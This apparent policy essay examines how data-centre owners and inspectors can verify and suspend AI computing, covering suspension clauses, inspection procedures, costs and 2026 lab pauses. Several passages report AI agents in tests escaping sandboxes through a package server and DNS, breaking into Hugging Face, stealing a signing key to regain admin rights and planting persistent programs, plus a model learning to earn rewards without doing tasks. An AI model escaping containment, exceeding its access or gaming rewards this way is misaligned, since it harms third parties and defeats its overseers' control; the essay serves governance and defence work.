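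The shorter delay and the searches of people suit evidence small enough to carry. The approval rule seems weaker, because inspectors could not leave for the site until a majority had agreed, and the inspected state could stall again when asked to approve the team. The article also does not explicitly cover data sent out over the network. In 24 hours, a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could send out 108 terabytes, enough for 54 copies of a two-terabyte model. The agency would need authority to record or block outgoing traffic from the moment it called the inspection.

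The most obvious objection to the draft is that its 16-chip limit is too low. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and say that individuals rarely own so many. But a university, a hospital group or a medium-sized company easily could. Three ordinary servers with eight chips each would exceed the limit. The definition also counts chips in the same building even if they are not connected, so three small firms that each rented space for one server might together create a cluster that none of them controlled. Inspectors could spend their time on medical imaging and miss a hidden facility elsewhere.

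The 16-chip limit makes more sense beside the draft's training bans. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and would take two years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations, or five years at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed. If the limit were about 750 H100s, as in the American remote-access rule of November 2026, an unmonitored cluster running at 40 percent could reach 10²⁴ in about 39 days. Sixteen chips may be too many for post-training, since they could pass its lower limit of 10²³ in about six months.

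Governments that accept the training bans cannot raise the chip limit very far without making the bans hard to enforce. Those that want only to supervise the largest frontier projects could set both limits much higher. The drafters describe 16 chips as twice the limit they called clearly safe in their book, and they would let the agency change it. A reasonable compromise might be to register small clusters but inspect only a few at random, though thousands of owners would still have to register.

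Data embassies could also place H under conflicting obligations. Suppose H has promised a foreign state that nobody will enter that state's rooms in O's building without its consent, and the rooms contain 500 AI chips. The MIRI draft would require H to give inspectors access within 24 hours. If the foreign state refused, H could not meet both obligations. A data embassy agreement should therefore presume consent for treaty inspectors, as Luxembourg's does for firefighters, but require managed access.

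### An inspector checks that A's cluster is idle

Suppose A has agreed to stop using its 60,000 chips while inspectors investigate a suspected banned training run. B, which is not under suspicion, keeps using its 40,000. An inspector has to confirm that A's chips are idle without seeing A's code. None of the precedents has a procedure for this, so the procedure below combines parts of several.

She first needs to know whether "idle" means that the chips are switched on without work or have no power at all. Suppose a working chip, with its share of the server, draws 1.4 kilowatts, and one that is switched on without work draws 0.2. A's halls then draw 12 megawatts when no job is running. A meter error of one percent, or 120 kilowatts, could hide about 100 working chips, which is more than six times the MIRI limit. If the power is supposed to be off, the same 100 working chips would draw about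 140 kilowatts in halls that should draw almost nothing.

A therefore saves what it needs and shuts down its servers, and O cuts the power to A's racks. O keeps the lights, alarms and fire protection on a separate circuit. The inspector puts numbered seals on the power switches and reads the meters with a representative from A and one from O. She also checks the batteries, backup generators and any cables from B's area. The main meter might not show a hundred chips running on B's supply, because they would add only about a quarter of one percent to B's consumption.

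If O has already installed meters for A's racks, the inspector can ask for earlier readings too. These should be hourly averages, because very frequent readings could reveal what the chips were computing. Hourly averages would still show that a large job had been running on Tuesday, even if A denied it.

Next, the inspector walks past all of A's racks with escorts. If each rack holds 60 chips, a working rack gives off about 84 kilowatts of heat, and its cooling is easy to notice. A's staff have covered the labels and drives, and the screens are dark. She carries no phone. Any measuring device comes in two identical copies. O picks one for her to use and takes the other apart to check that it cannot record anything else. This protects A from a device designed to steal data, and the inspector from one that O has altered to show a false reading.

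The inspector also has to check that the chips are still there, because A might have moved some to an undeclared building and left empty cases in their place. She uses random selective access to compare serial numbers with the register. If ten of A's 1,000 racks contained only empty cases, checking 20 racks at random would have about an 18 percent chance of finding at least one of them. For a 95 percent chance, she would have to check about 260 racks, which would take one team nearly 22 hours at five minutes each. She chooses the racks herself, just before the escorts open them, so that A cannot prepare those racks in advance and leave others empty.

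None of this requires A's code, passwords or encryption keys. The inspector records the meter readings, the seal numbers, the racks she checked and any serial number that did not match. A and O get copies of this record before she leaves. Guards check her equipment and search her for storage media. She must have agreed to this in advance, because she could otherwise claim immunity from a search.

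The result is only weak evidence that the shutdown will last until next week. A could wait for the inspector to leave, break the seals and restart from a checkpoint. She could leave cameras pointed at the power switches, if the rules of the zone allow them, or an alarm that reports any use of power directly to her agency. For a long pause, resident inspectors like those at Votkinsk seem more reliable, because they could check the site when the alarm sounded.

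She also cannot rule out that A has copied its model to another data centre and carried on training there. If the agency suspects this, it needs to inspect that site too, which it may not have found yet.

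## What an emergency suspension does and how a cluster is stopped

Laboratory A had agreed in advance to leave its chips idle for the inspector, and it had time to save its work first. In an emergency, company O may have only minutes to decide whether to stop A's machines, and A may object. A suspension rule settles as much as possible beforehand, so that O's duty officer doesn't have to negotiate with A while files are being copied out of the data centre.

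### The eight parts of a suspension rule

A complete rule has eight parts. The last column of the table shows what O and A might agree on for a suspected theft of A's weights.

| Part | Question | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What event allows a suspension? | More than 50 gigabytes leave A's machines without an approved transfer |
| Standard of proof | How sure must O be? | Reasonable suspicion at first, clear evidence after 24 hours |
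| Person who decides | Who gives the order? | O's duty security officer, or A's |
| Scope | What stops? | The account involved and A's outgoing connections, but not A's training |
| Notice | Whom does O tell, and when? | A's duty officer, within ten minutes of the order |
| Time limit | When does the order lapse? | After 24 hours, unless an outside reviewer extends it |
| Review | Who checks the decision? | The same reviewer, with access to O's logs |
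| Conditions for restart | What must happen first? | A replaces the stolen credentials, and O finds no other way out |

A link running at ten gigabits per second can send out 50 gigabytes in 40 seconds, so software has to detect the trigger. The standard of proof can then rise over time, because O knows very little in the first minute but should know much more by the next day.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule for its own work, set out in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams at any hour. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

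That seems sensible for a developer, which suffers the consequences of its own mistakes. If O applied the rule to A, it could stop a competitor over any alert that nobody disproved within half an hour. Thirty minutes is also slightly too long to prevent a theft, since a thief could copy out a two-terabyte model in 27. O would do better to slow A's outgoing connection at once and use the half hour to investigate.

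Suspension is easy to confuse with other events that leave chips idle or a model unavailable. Termination ends the agreement, so it needs no conditions for restart. A grid operator orders a power cut to reduce demand during a shortage, regardless of what the chips are computing. O may be able to comply by switching to its own generators while A's job keeps running, so a grid order is an unreliable way to stop a dangerous job.

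A force majeure clause excuses a party from its contractual duties when an event outside its control, such as a flood, prevents it from carrying them out. In a suspension, somebody chooses to stop machines that could still run. O might be tempted to describe that choice as an unavoidable event, which is one reason to record who gave the order.

A recall withdraws a model from its users wherever the model runs. If A also serves customers from a data centre in another country, a suspension at O's site does not affect those customers. A recall would cut them off but leave A's 60,000 chips free for other work.

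### Five ways to stop the work

The technical steps below run from the mildest to the most severe.

| Step | What stops | What continues | Evidence that survives | Other tenants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke one account | New logins, and open sessions if O closes them | Jobs already running | Logs, files and working memory | Unaffected |
| Cut outside network links | Copying out, remote commands and service to customers | Training that needs nothing from outside | Logs, files and working memory | Unaffected only if they have separate links |
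| Halt one job | That job | The tenant's other jobs | Logs and files; memory only if someone copies it first | Usually unaffected |
| Save a checkpoint and drain the cluster | All jobs on the chosen machines, once they have saved | Storage, monitoring and the machines themselves | Logs, files and the new checkpoint, but not all of memory | Unaffected if O drains only one tenant's machines |
| Remove power | Everything on that supply | Anything on batteries, generators or another supply | Only what the machines had already written to disk | Anyone who shares the supply, cooling or storage goes down too |

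OpenAI used most of these steps in July 2026 against its own AI agents. According to OpenAI's later technical report, it was testing how well two of its models could attack computers, with some safeguards switched off and no direct internet access. The agents could still reach Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, and on 8 July they reached the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July, they used exposed credentials and software flaws to break into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they expected to find material to help with the test.

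OpenAI had already revoked credentials once by then. On 5 July its staff discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory, so the staff took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents were on the internet through a different flaw. On 19 July, agents using another model found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in the server's files, and used it to make themselves administrators again. Revoking credentials does not keep out an intruder who can issue new ones, so O also has to replace the signing keys.

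To cut the outside links, O has to know about all of them. OpenAI's test machines had no direct route to the internet, but Artifactory did. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes how another OpenAI agent got out in September through DNS, the service that looks up internet addresses. If A and B share such a service, O cannot shut it off for A without disturbing B. O also needs a separate connection for its administrators, or it may lock them out along with the intruder.

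Halting a job is technically simple, but people hesitate to do it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to the cyber test, but the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop it. On 19 July, an alert came at 12:03, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37.

The response began faster in the September case. The monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent got out, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The run should then have stopped automatically. When it didn't, staff were unsure whether they were supposed to stop it, and about two and a half hours passed before somebody did.

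OpenAI also found that staff had misjudged some other alerts. When an agent failed to get the information it was seeking, they assumed it had stayed contained, even though its requests had reached outside services. Crossing the boundary is a better trigger, whether or not the agent gains anything from it.

Draining means the machines accept no new jobs while the current ones finish. A training run may have weeks left, so A has to save a checkpoint and end the job early. A full checkpoint is larger than the weights because it also holds the other values needed to resume training. Saving a 14-terabyte checkpoint to storage that accepts 100 gigabytes a second takes less than two and a half minutes.

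The best order of action therefore sometimes differs from the order of severity. During a theft, O should cut the outside links first and let A save afterwards, when the delay no longer helps the thief. If the job itself may be attacking the storage system, O should not let A save, but can freeze the job without ending it. Freezing keeps the contents of memory for investigators, although a training run on thousands of chips may fail when some of them stop responding. If A uses confidential computing, only A can help investigators read that memory.

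Removing power is the surest way to stop the machines in the hall, but it also wipes their working memory and can damage files they were writing. O should shut down the servers first if there is time, and should keep the logs on a system with its own power supply. The cooling should run a little longer than the chips, because they will still be hot when they stop.

After a stop, the cluster still has to be cleaned up. In July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts, wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew were compromised, and began rebuilding the whole cluster. Reinstalling a machine also erases evidence, so someone should copy its disks first.

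### What three idle days cost

Suppose all 100,000 chips in the invented facility stand idle for 72 hours. If an hour on one chip is worth $2, the lost computing is worth 100,000 × $2 × 72, or $14.4 million. The $2 price is an assumption. At $5 an hour, the lost computing would be worth $36 million.

The suspension saves little on electricity. If an idle chip draws 1.2 kilowatts less than a working one, the facility uses 8,640 megawatt-hours less over the three days. At $50 per megawatt-hour, that saves about $430,000, or three percent of the loss.

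A sudden stop also destroys the work done since the last checkpoint. If both laboratories save every three hours, this is an hour and a half of work on average, worth $300,000 across the site. Stopping just after a checkpoint would avoid nearly all of this loss.

But the last checkpoint may be unusable. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. It discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour began, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Repeating three days of training on A's 60,000 chips would cost another $8.64 million.

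The cost of a suspension depends most on its scope. If only A is under suspicion, stopping A alone for 72 hours costs $8.64 million, while stopping the whole site also costs B $5.76 million for a problem it did not cause. Twenty false alarms a year that each stop 1,000 chips for 12 hours would cost $480,000, but if each stopped the whole site, they would cost $48 million. O can justify acting on weak evidence if it can stop a single job, but it needs much better evidence if it can only cut power to the whole site.

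### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

The pauses the two companies announced in 2026 were much narrower than their headlines suggested. Most of them involved reinforcement learning (RL), which is training that rewards a model for doing well on tasks it attempts.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | What has resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | RL training on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Some research, under stronger controls | The training had resumed by 18 August |
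| OpenAI, largest planned RL run | The whole run | Smaller training runs and tests | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, after incidents disclosed on 30 July | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models, for several weeks | Training in other environments | Most had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Attacks by its own agents on the repaired defences | Resumed on 1 October, except for the model that got out |

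OpenAI treated the model behind most of the July attack more severely than the rest. According to its report, staff had shut down that family of models and locked the weights by 23 July, and the company stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the family. OpenAI had full control of its own systems and still needed at least six days to find every running copy, so O should not expect to find all of A's copies at once.

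OpenAI reviewed and restarted other work one workload at a time. It had first paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. The conditions for restarting included stronger isolation and constant monitoring. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity being monitored, so a laboratory with 50,000 chips on such work would need about 10,000 more. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had restarted the largest run but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

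Anthropic's pause followed three cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cyber tests. A training environment is a type of task with its scoring rules, so Anthropic could withdraw the riskiest tasks and continue the rest of the training. At the end of August, some environments were still paused pending human review, and others pending better monitoring software. The company does not appear to have since reported whether these have resumed.

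The September pause was broader. OpenAI halted "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly) for our most capable models". The wording doesn't make clear whether "with tool-use" also limits training and evaluation, or which models count as the most capable. OpenAI could settle these questions internally, but a supplier that received the sentence as an order would have to guess, and could breach its contract by reading the order too broadly.

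Reports also differ over the reason for the September pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, connects it with a disclosure a few hours earlier about agents on federal websites. OpenAI's incident report, which Business Standard quotes, attributes it to the escape through DNS. The company's account seems more reliable here, because its conditions for restarting were to confirm that the gap was closed and to test the system further.

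Those tests required computers and capable models. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the repaired environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A literal ban on all use would have prevented the tests OpenAI needed before restarting. A suspension rule should therefore exempt supervised repair and testing.

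OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models 11 days after pausing them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it decided for itself when that condition was met. This is a reasonable standard for a company restraining itself, but in a lease it would let O keep A switched off for as long as O claimed not to be confident.

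In all these pauses, developers stopped their own work. No operator locked out a tenant, and no court or regulator is known to have ordered a stop. When OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August, it told the US administration voluntarily, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios also notes that in February Anthropic had weakened an earlier commitment to pause training, so its summer pause was a new decision. The pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop selected work and restart it within weeks, but poor evidence of what would happen if A wanted to continue.

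They also show that O has limited ability to suspend only part of a job. Anthropic could withdraw particular tasks, and OpenAI could stop particular models from using tools, because both could see inside their own jobs. O cannot see inside A's jobs, so if the agreed scope is "no tool use by the new model", A has to carry out the suspension, and O can only check it crudely or stop the whole job.

*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the summer pauses, points out that neither company stopped completely and that the campaign group PauseAI wants a far broader and longer pause. Such a pause would need a way to stop developers who did not agree to it.

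### The Pause Button proposal

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global "Compute Pause Button" to halt AI training that uses more than a set amount of computing. One of the co-authors works for PauseAI. The button is a system of controls on chips and their owners, and most of these controls would have to be in place before anyone started a dangerous run.

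The first group of controls would be in the hardware. A chip could have a cap on how much computing it does, or need a fresh licence to keep working. Manufacturers could fix which chips can work together, and model locking would restrict where a finished model could run. Large clusters could also shut down automatically or on remote command if they passed the limit.

The second group would track chips and their users through a global register, records of who has held each chip, and identity checks on buyers. The third would be export controls and limits on chip production, which would give the other measures legal force. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the three groups to the legs of a tripod, because the system would probably collapse if any one were missing. A licence built into a chip is of little use, for example, if a factory somewhere sells chips that do not need one.

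They also separate setting the rules from enforcing them and from checking compliance. They compare this to income tax, where the law sets the rate, employers withhold the money from wages, and auditors look for people who have evaded the tax.

Regulators discuss limits such as 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster and 10²⁵ operations in total for a training run. If the invented facility used H100 chips, it would be almost exactly at the cluster limit. A's 60,000 chips, running at 40 percent of full speed, would reach the training limit in less than five days. A cap at that level would come close to banning frontier training, and would stop a run whether or not anything had gone wrong.

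Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge the main obstacles. Some of the hardware was not ready when they wrote, and they do not assume that governments have the will to agree. Any fixed limit also becomes outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. They suggest that experts revise the limit regularly, partly by testing what models can do with a given amount of computing, but consider such tests too imprecise to use without a large safety margin.

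Chips already in use, such as O's 100,000, would presumably lack the new controls, so governments would have to replace them, modify them or monitor them by other means. A remote shutdown command would also be a tempting target, since anyone who stole the ability to send it could stop competitors' clusters or a country's public services.

A limit on training would also not have stopped the emergency of July 2026 once it began, though it might have prevented OpenAI from training such capable models. The attack took place during tests, after most of the training compute had been used. Stopping it required somebody to notice what the agents were doing and halt them.

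### When the weights have already left

Suppose O discovers at noon that a complete copy of A's weights left during the night. O suspends A's accounts, cuts its outside links and halts its jobs, but none of these steps affects the copy.

The thief would need few chips to run the stolen model. A two-terabyte model fits in the memory of 25 H100 chips, with a few more for working space. If the thief compressed it from two bytes per weight to half a byte, with some loss of quality, it would fit in seven. An ordinary server holds eight, so the thief would not have to declare the machine even under the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit.

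The July attack had a smaller version of this problem. The agents planted a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Halting the agents at OpenAI would have cut off new commands, but OpenAI could not remove the program from another company's machines, so Hugging Face had to do it.

O's suspension can still keep the thief from taking newer checkpoints, and it preserves the evidence of how the copy left. It also gives A time to search for other copies and change its encryption keys. New keys protect the files A still holds, but they cannot lock a copy the thief has already decrypted. A stolen copy that is still encrypted is useless to a thief who never obtained the old key. Model locking might help if the weights could run only on approved chips, but it would have to be in place before the theft.

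The most useful part of the rule is then that A should warn other data centres and the companies its model could help to attack. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found in its agents' files. Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own break-in, which helped the two companies realise they were investigating the same attack.

Keeping A switched off for months would not bring the weights back. O should let A restart once they have closed the route the thief used and checked for others, because a new model trained before then could be stolen the same way. A may need some of its chips much sooner, to find out what the stolen model can do and how to defend against it.

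## Suspension clauses in compute contracts

Company O can stop laboratory A's machines within minutes, but the lease determines whether O is allowed to and who pays for the idle chips. Most such contracts are secret. CoreWeave, a GPU rental company, has filed two of its contracts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with the prices and many of the time limits blacked out.

### Two contracts from one supplier

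CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, lets CoreWeave suspend service only on a short list of grounds. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta leaves the decision mostly to CoreWeave. The table sorts the terms of both agreements into the eight parts of a suspension rule.

| Part | OpenAI's contract | Meta's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A legal order, an agreed outage, an event outside CoreWeave's control, unpaid bills, or OpenAI's own request | Emergency maintenance, the security of CoreWeave's or its suppliers' systems, a legal order, or unpaid bills |
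| Standard of proof | A police or court order must expressly require the suspension; a regulator's demand must be legally binding | None |
| Person who decides | Usually the authority that gives the order, or OpenAI | CoreWeave, in its "sole discretion" |
| Scope | For a legal order, only what compliance requires | Anything up to a complete loss of access |
| Notice | Immediately, unless the law forbids it | As soon as possible for a legal order; none for a security problem |
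| Time limit | The shortest time that resolves the cause | "Temporarily", with no number of days |
| Review | CoreWeave must help OpenAI challenge a police or court order | Meta may seek a court's protection against a legal order |
| Conditions for restart | The cause has ended; CoreWeave must make its best efforts to restore service | None |

OpenAI also stops paying for service it does not receive, unless a breach by OpenAI was the only reason for the legal order. Meta's suspension clause has no such provision.

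OpenAI's contract gives CoreWeave no right to stop a dangerous model. If OpenAI or its users break the law or CoreWeave's usage policy, CoreWeave can make OpenAI cover any resulting third-party claims, but it cannot end the contract for that reason. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had been running on CoreWeave's machines under these terms, CoreWeave could have warned OpenAI. Without a request to suspend or a legal order, it would apparently have had to keep the machines running during the attack.

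Meta's contract would have let CoreWeave act if the agents had threatened CoreWeave's own network. An attack on an unrelated company would not clearly have qualified, even though that company might have needed help more urgently.

A tenant should also read the attachments. In OpenAI's contract, they override the main text wherever the two conflict, so a suspension right in an attached policy could remove many of the protections listed in the table.

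Smaller customers usually have to accept a supplier's standard terms. Under its 2025 terms, Amazon Web Services (AWS) could suspend a customer as soon as it gave notice, if it decided that the customer's use was a security risk or could expose AWS to liability. The customer still owed any fees that built up during the suspension. Google Cloud's terms gave customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its usage policy, but let Google act at once if it reasonably believed that the use could harm its systems or other customers.

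### What lenders and tenants want

A company that buys tens of thousands of chips usually borrows much of the money, and the lender expects to be repaid from the tenant's rent. Suppose O borrows $2 billion to buy the 60,000 chips that A rents. At $2 an hour for each chip, A pays $2.88 million a day, or about $4.2 billion over a four-year lease. If A can leave on 90 days' notice, O can count on only $259 million of that rent, about an eighth of the loan.

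O might find another tenant, but A is most likely to leave when demand for computing has fallen, so the replacement would pay less. The chips also lose value as manufacturers bring out faster ones. A lender will therefore want a long commitment that A cannot cancel. It will also dislike a broad suspension right if A stops paying while its machines are off.

Meta's contract protects a lender better because, if CoreWeave ends it over a breach by Meta, Meta owes all the remaining fees, less whatever CoreWeave earns by selling the machines or renting them to someone else. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also mostly non-cancellable, except after a serious breach that the other side fails to correct, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

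Tenants care more about having time to react. Notice lets A save its work and look for other chips. A cure period, which is time to correct a breach before the other side may terminate, protects A from losing a data centre over a late report or an employee's mistake. OpenAI's contract extends this period if the party in breach is using its best efforts to correct the problem and can still do so within a set time, but it doesn't allow the extension for unpaid bills.

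A also needs help moving out. It could transfer its weights quickly, but ten petabytes of training data and old checkpoints would take about 93 days over a ten-gigabit link. If either side terminates OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave, CoreWeave has to continue the service for a transition period, paid for by OpenAI, and give at least two weeks' notice before that period ends.

Some tenants also negotiate the right to leave if the supplier is late. Google, which rents chips from SpaceX too, could terminate the contract or take fewer chips for a lower fee if SpaceX missed a delivery date in September 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*.

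None of this suits an emergency, because nobody should have to wait through a 30-day cure period while A's machines attack a hospital. O can avoid this problem by separating its power to suspend from its power to terminate, so that it can suspend the dangerous job at once but must give A the cure period before terminating the lease.

### The Colossus lease

Anthropic's lease with SpaceX is unusually easy to leave for a contract of its size. The lease began in May 2026 with the whole of Colossus 1, and later that month SpaceX disclosed that it also covered capacity at Colossus II. According to SpaceX's prospectus of 20 May, as quoted by Willison, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months, and either party can end the lease on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total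 over the three years.

About a week later, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the company had not made a multi-year commitment. *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (Malik, 2026) reports that he called the deal a "180-day lease with 90-day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* treated this as contradicting the three-year figure.

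SpaceX's amended prospectus of 1 June largely reconciles the two accounts. Either party may give 90 days' notice of termination after the first three months, so the lease would last at least about 180 days. If neither party gave notice, it would end in May 2029. Musk's wording could also mean 180 days followed by another 90, but the prospectus does not support that reading.

The contract might settle such questions, but neither company appears to have published it. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the SEC's staff asked SpaceX on 29 May whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreements. SpaceX replied that it did not have to, because its business did not depend substantially on them. It argued that it could easily find other customers or use the chips itself, and that either side could leave the contract on 90 days' notice.

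The companies have since enlarged the deal and postponed the first possible exit.

| Term | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Most that Anthropic would pay | About $45 billion | $120.5 billion |
| First date for giving notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
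| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |
| Last date | May 2029 | Some time in 2029 |

If either side gave notice at the earliest date allowed, the first agreement would end around April 2027 and the second around June. In November, an unconfirmed account of a meeting with analysts suggested that Anthropic would not continue past the middle of 2027. According to Infobae, Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected Anthropic to stay beyond then, and neither side was known to have given notice.

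Once the first periods end, SpaceX will be able to count on only about three months' rent at any time, roughly $9.3 billion or eight percent of the headline figure. SpaceX's claim that it does not depend on the lease has also become harder to defend, because an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided about $5 billion, or 34.5 percent, of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue.

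### Musk's right to "reclaim the compute"

On the day the companies announced the lease, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's models did anything to "harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, reports that the press release did not mention this right and that it was unclear whether the contract did. No later filing appears to have confirmed the right, so it is best treated as a public statement by the chief executive rather than a term of the lease.

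The exit terms that the companies have disclosed are much too slow to stop a dangerous model. If Claude caused a disaster in December 2026, SpaceX could not give notice on the first agreement until January or get the machines back until about April. Once notice is possible, however, SpaceX can leave without proving any harm, so Musk could carry out his threat for any reason or none. The contract may contain a faster right that neither company has disclosed, such as one that applies after a serious breach.

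Musk's sentence gives a trigger for suspension but no standard of proof or notice period. "The compute" presumably means all of it, including machines serving ordinary customers. "Reclaim" sounds permanent, which would explain why Musk mentioned no time limit or conditions for restart, but then it would be a right to terminate, not suspend.

Musk also did not say who would decide. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes Musk himself would and calls the statement a new supply risk for Anthropic. A decision by SpaceX's board might not be much more independent. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk was to hold about 82.4 percent of the votes after its stock market listing, enough to choose the whole board.

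Anthropic would have no appeal under the statement. It could sue, but a court might take months to rule, and Anthropic would be without the chips in the meantime unless the judge ordered SpaceX to restore access.

### Whether an owner should be able to stop a tenant

The main argument for giving the owner a right to suspend jobs is that it can act faster than a court or a ministry. It can halt a job in minutes, whereas officials may need days to understand what is happening and may be in another country. The tenant could act just as quickly but has reasons to hesitate. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's responders took more than five hours after an alert to begin stopping their own tests. An owner that knows about an attack also has a moral reason to stop supplying the machines for it, and the victims might sue the owner if it does nothing.

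This argument assumes that the owner can find out what A is doing. O cannot see inside A's jobs, but outsiders can sometimes supply the evidence, as they did before Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli military unit in 2025. That August, the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, which gathers electronic intelligence, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft examined its own business records, including accounts and internal messages, without opening the unit's files. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence for parts of the report and had disabled some of the storage and AI services the unit used.

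Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, which gave it a fairly specific rule to apply. It withdrew only particular services and left others running. But the decision took seven weeks, and the Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data elsewhere within days of the first article. Microsoft could refuse further help but could not take back what the unit already had. The case is good evidence that a supplier can enforce a rule about use without reading its customer's data, though Microsoft was not competing with the unit and had no commercial reason to cut it off.

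SpaceX competes with its tenant. Musk has said it might want the machines back if computing became scarce, and SpaceX warned investors in its prospectus that it needs far more AI chips than it can get. An accusation against Claude could then be a convenient way to get 220,000 of them back. The temptation may be weaker at Colossus 1, because SpaceX had trouble using that site for Grok. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bloomberg blamed the trouble on mismatched chips and delays in the links to SpaceX's other data centres.

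However, the rent gives SpaceX a reason not to suspend Anthropic's access. At full capacity, SpaceX would lose about $3.1 billion for every month that it kept Anthropic out and found no replacement. This should discourage false accusations, but it also makes SpaceX a less reliable guard, since it would have the same reason to ignore a real danger.

"Harm humanity" is also far too vague to guide an on-call engineer. It could mean a cyberattack, a chatbot's political bias or the loss of millions of jobs. According to IBTimes UK, Musk called Claude "misanthropic and evil" in February 2026 because he thought it was biased against several groups, including white people and men. In May, after meeting senior staff at Anthropic, he was satisfied that the company was doing enough to make Claude good for humanity. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80 percent chance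 of lasting two years. He thought the main risk was that Musk would change his mind, more than the wording of any provision.

A sudden stop would also hurt the tenant's users. Anthropic used the capacity at Colossus 1 to raise its customers' usage limits for Claude, so losing it might mean tighter limits within hours. Even planned withdrawals can disrupt customers when notice is short. In May 2026, SpaceX's AI subsidiary gave customers about two weeks' notice before retiring eight of its own models, and one customer complained of having just spent time and money moving to one of them.

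Suspending Anthropic's access to Colossus 1 may not stop Claude either, because Anthropic also runs it on other suppliers' machines. Reclaiming the data centre would interrupt an attack only if the attack was running there.

Companies further up the supply chain can also put pressure on a tenant. A disputed report in 2026 claimed that Nvidia had sought to approve the customers of cloud companies that use its chips, but the claim is too uncertain to show how the industry works. If it were true, Nvidia could prevent a laboratory from signing a lease, and the laboratory might never learn why. OpenAI's contract would not entitle CoreWeave to suspend service if Nvidia objected, but a company that needs next year's chips might find it hard to refuse Nvidia. A should therefore ask O to disclose anyone else whose approval it needs, and to promise that losing such approval is not a ground for suspension.

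These objections count against a broad suspension right that a competitor exercises alone, but they are weaker against a right to stop a particular attack for a day while an independent party reviews the evidence.

### A narrower clause

The clause below is an invented example for O and A, written in plain words. A lawyer would need to make it much longer.

1. **Trigger.** O may suspend work by A only if a job on O's machines is breaking into other people's computers, damaging the data centre, or sending out model weights without A's approval. A model's opinions, its effect on the economy and its success against O's products are never grounds.
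2. **Proof.** O needs logs, or a report from an identified victim, that would make a neutral engineer suspect one of these events. After 24 hours it needs clear evidence.
3. **Decision.** O's duty security officer decides. Nobody who works on O's own AI models may take part or see the evidence.
4. **Scope.** O first asks A to stop the job, and acts itself if A has not done so within 15 minutes. It may act at once if weights are leaving or an attack is already causing damage. It stops only the jobs, accounts and network links involved, and leaves A's service to its customers running unless that service is part of the problem.
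5. **Notice.** O telephones A's duty officer before it acts, or within ten minutes afterwards if it cannot wait. It sends its evidence within two hours.
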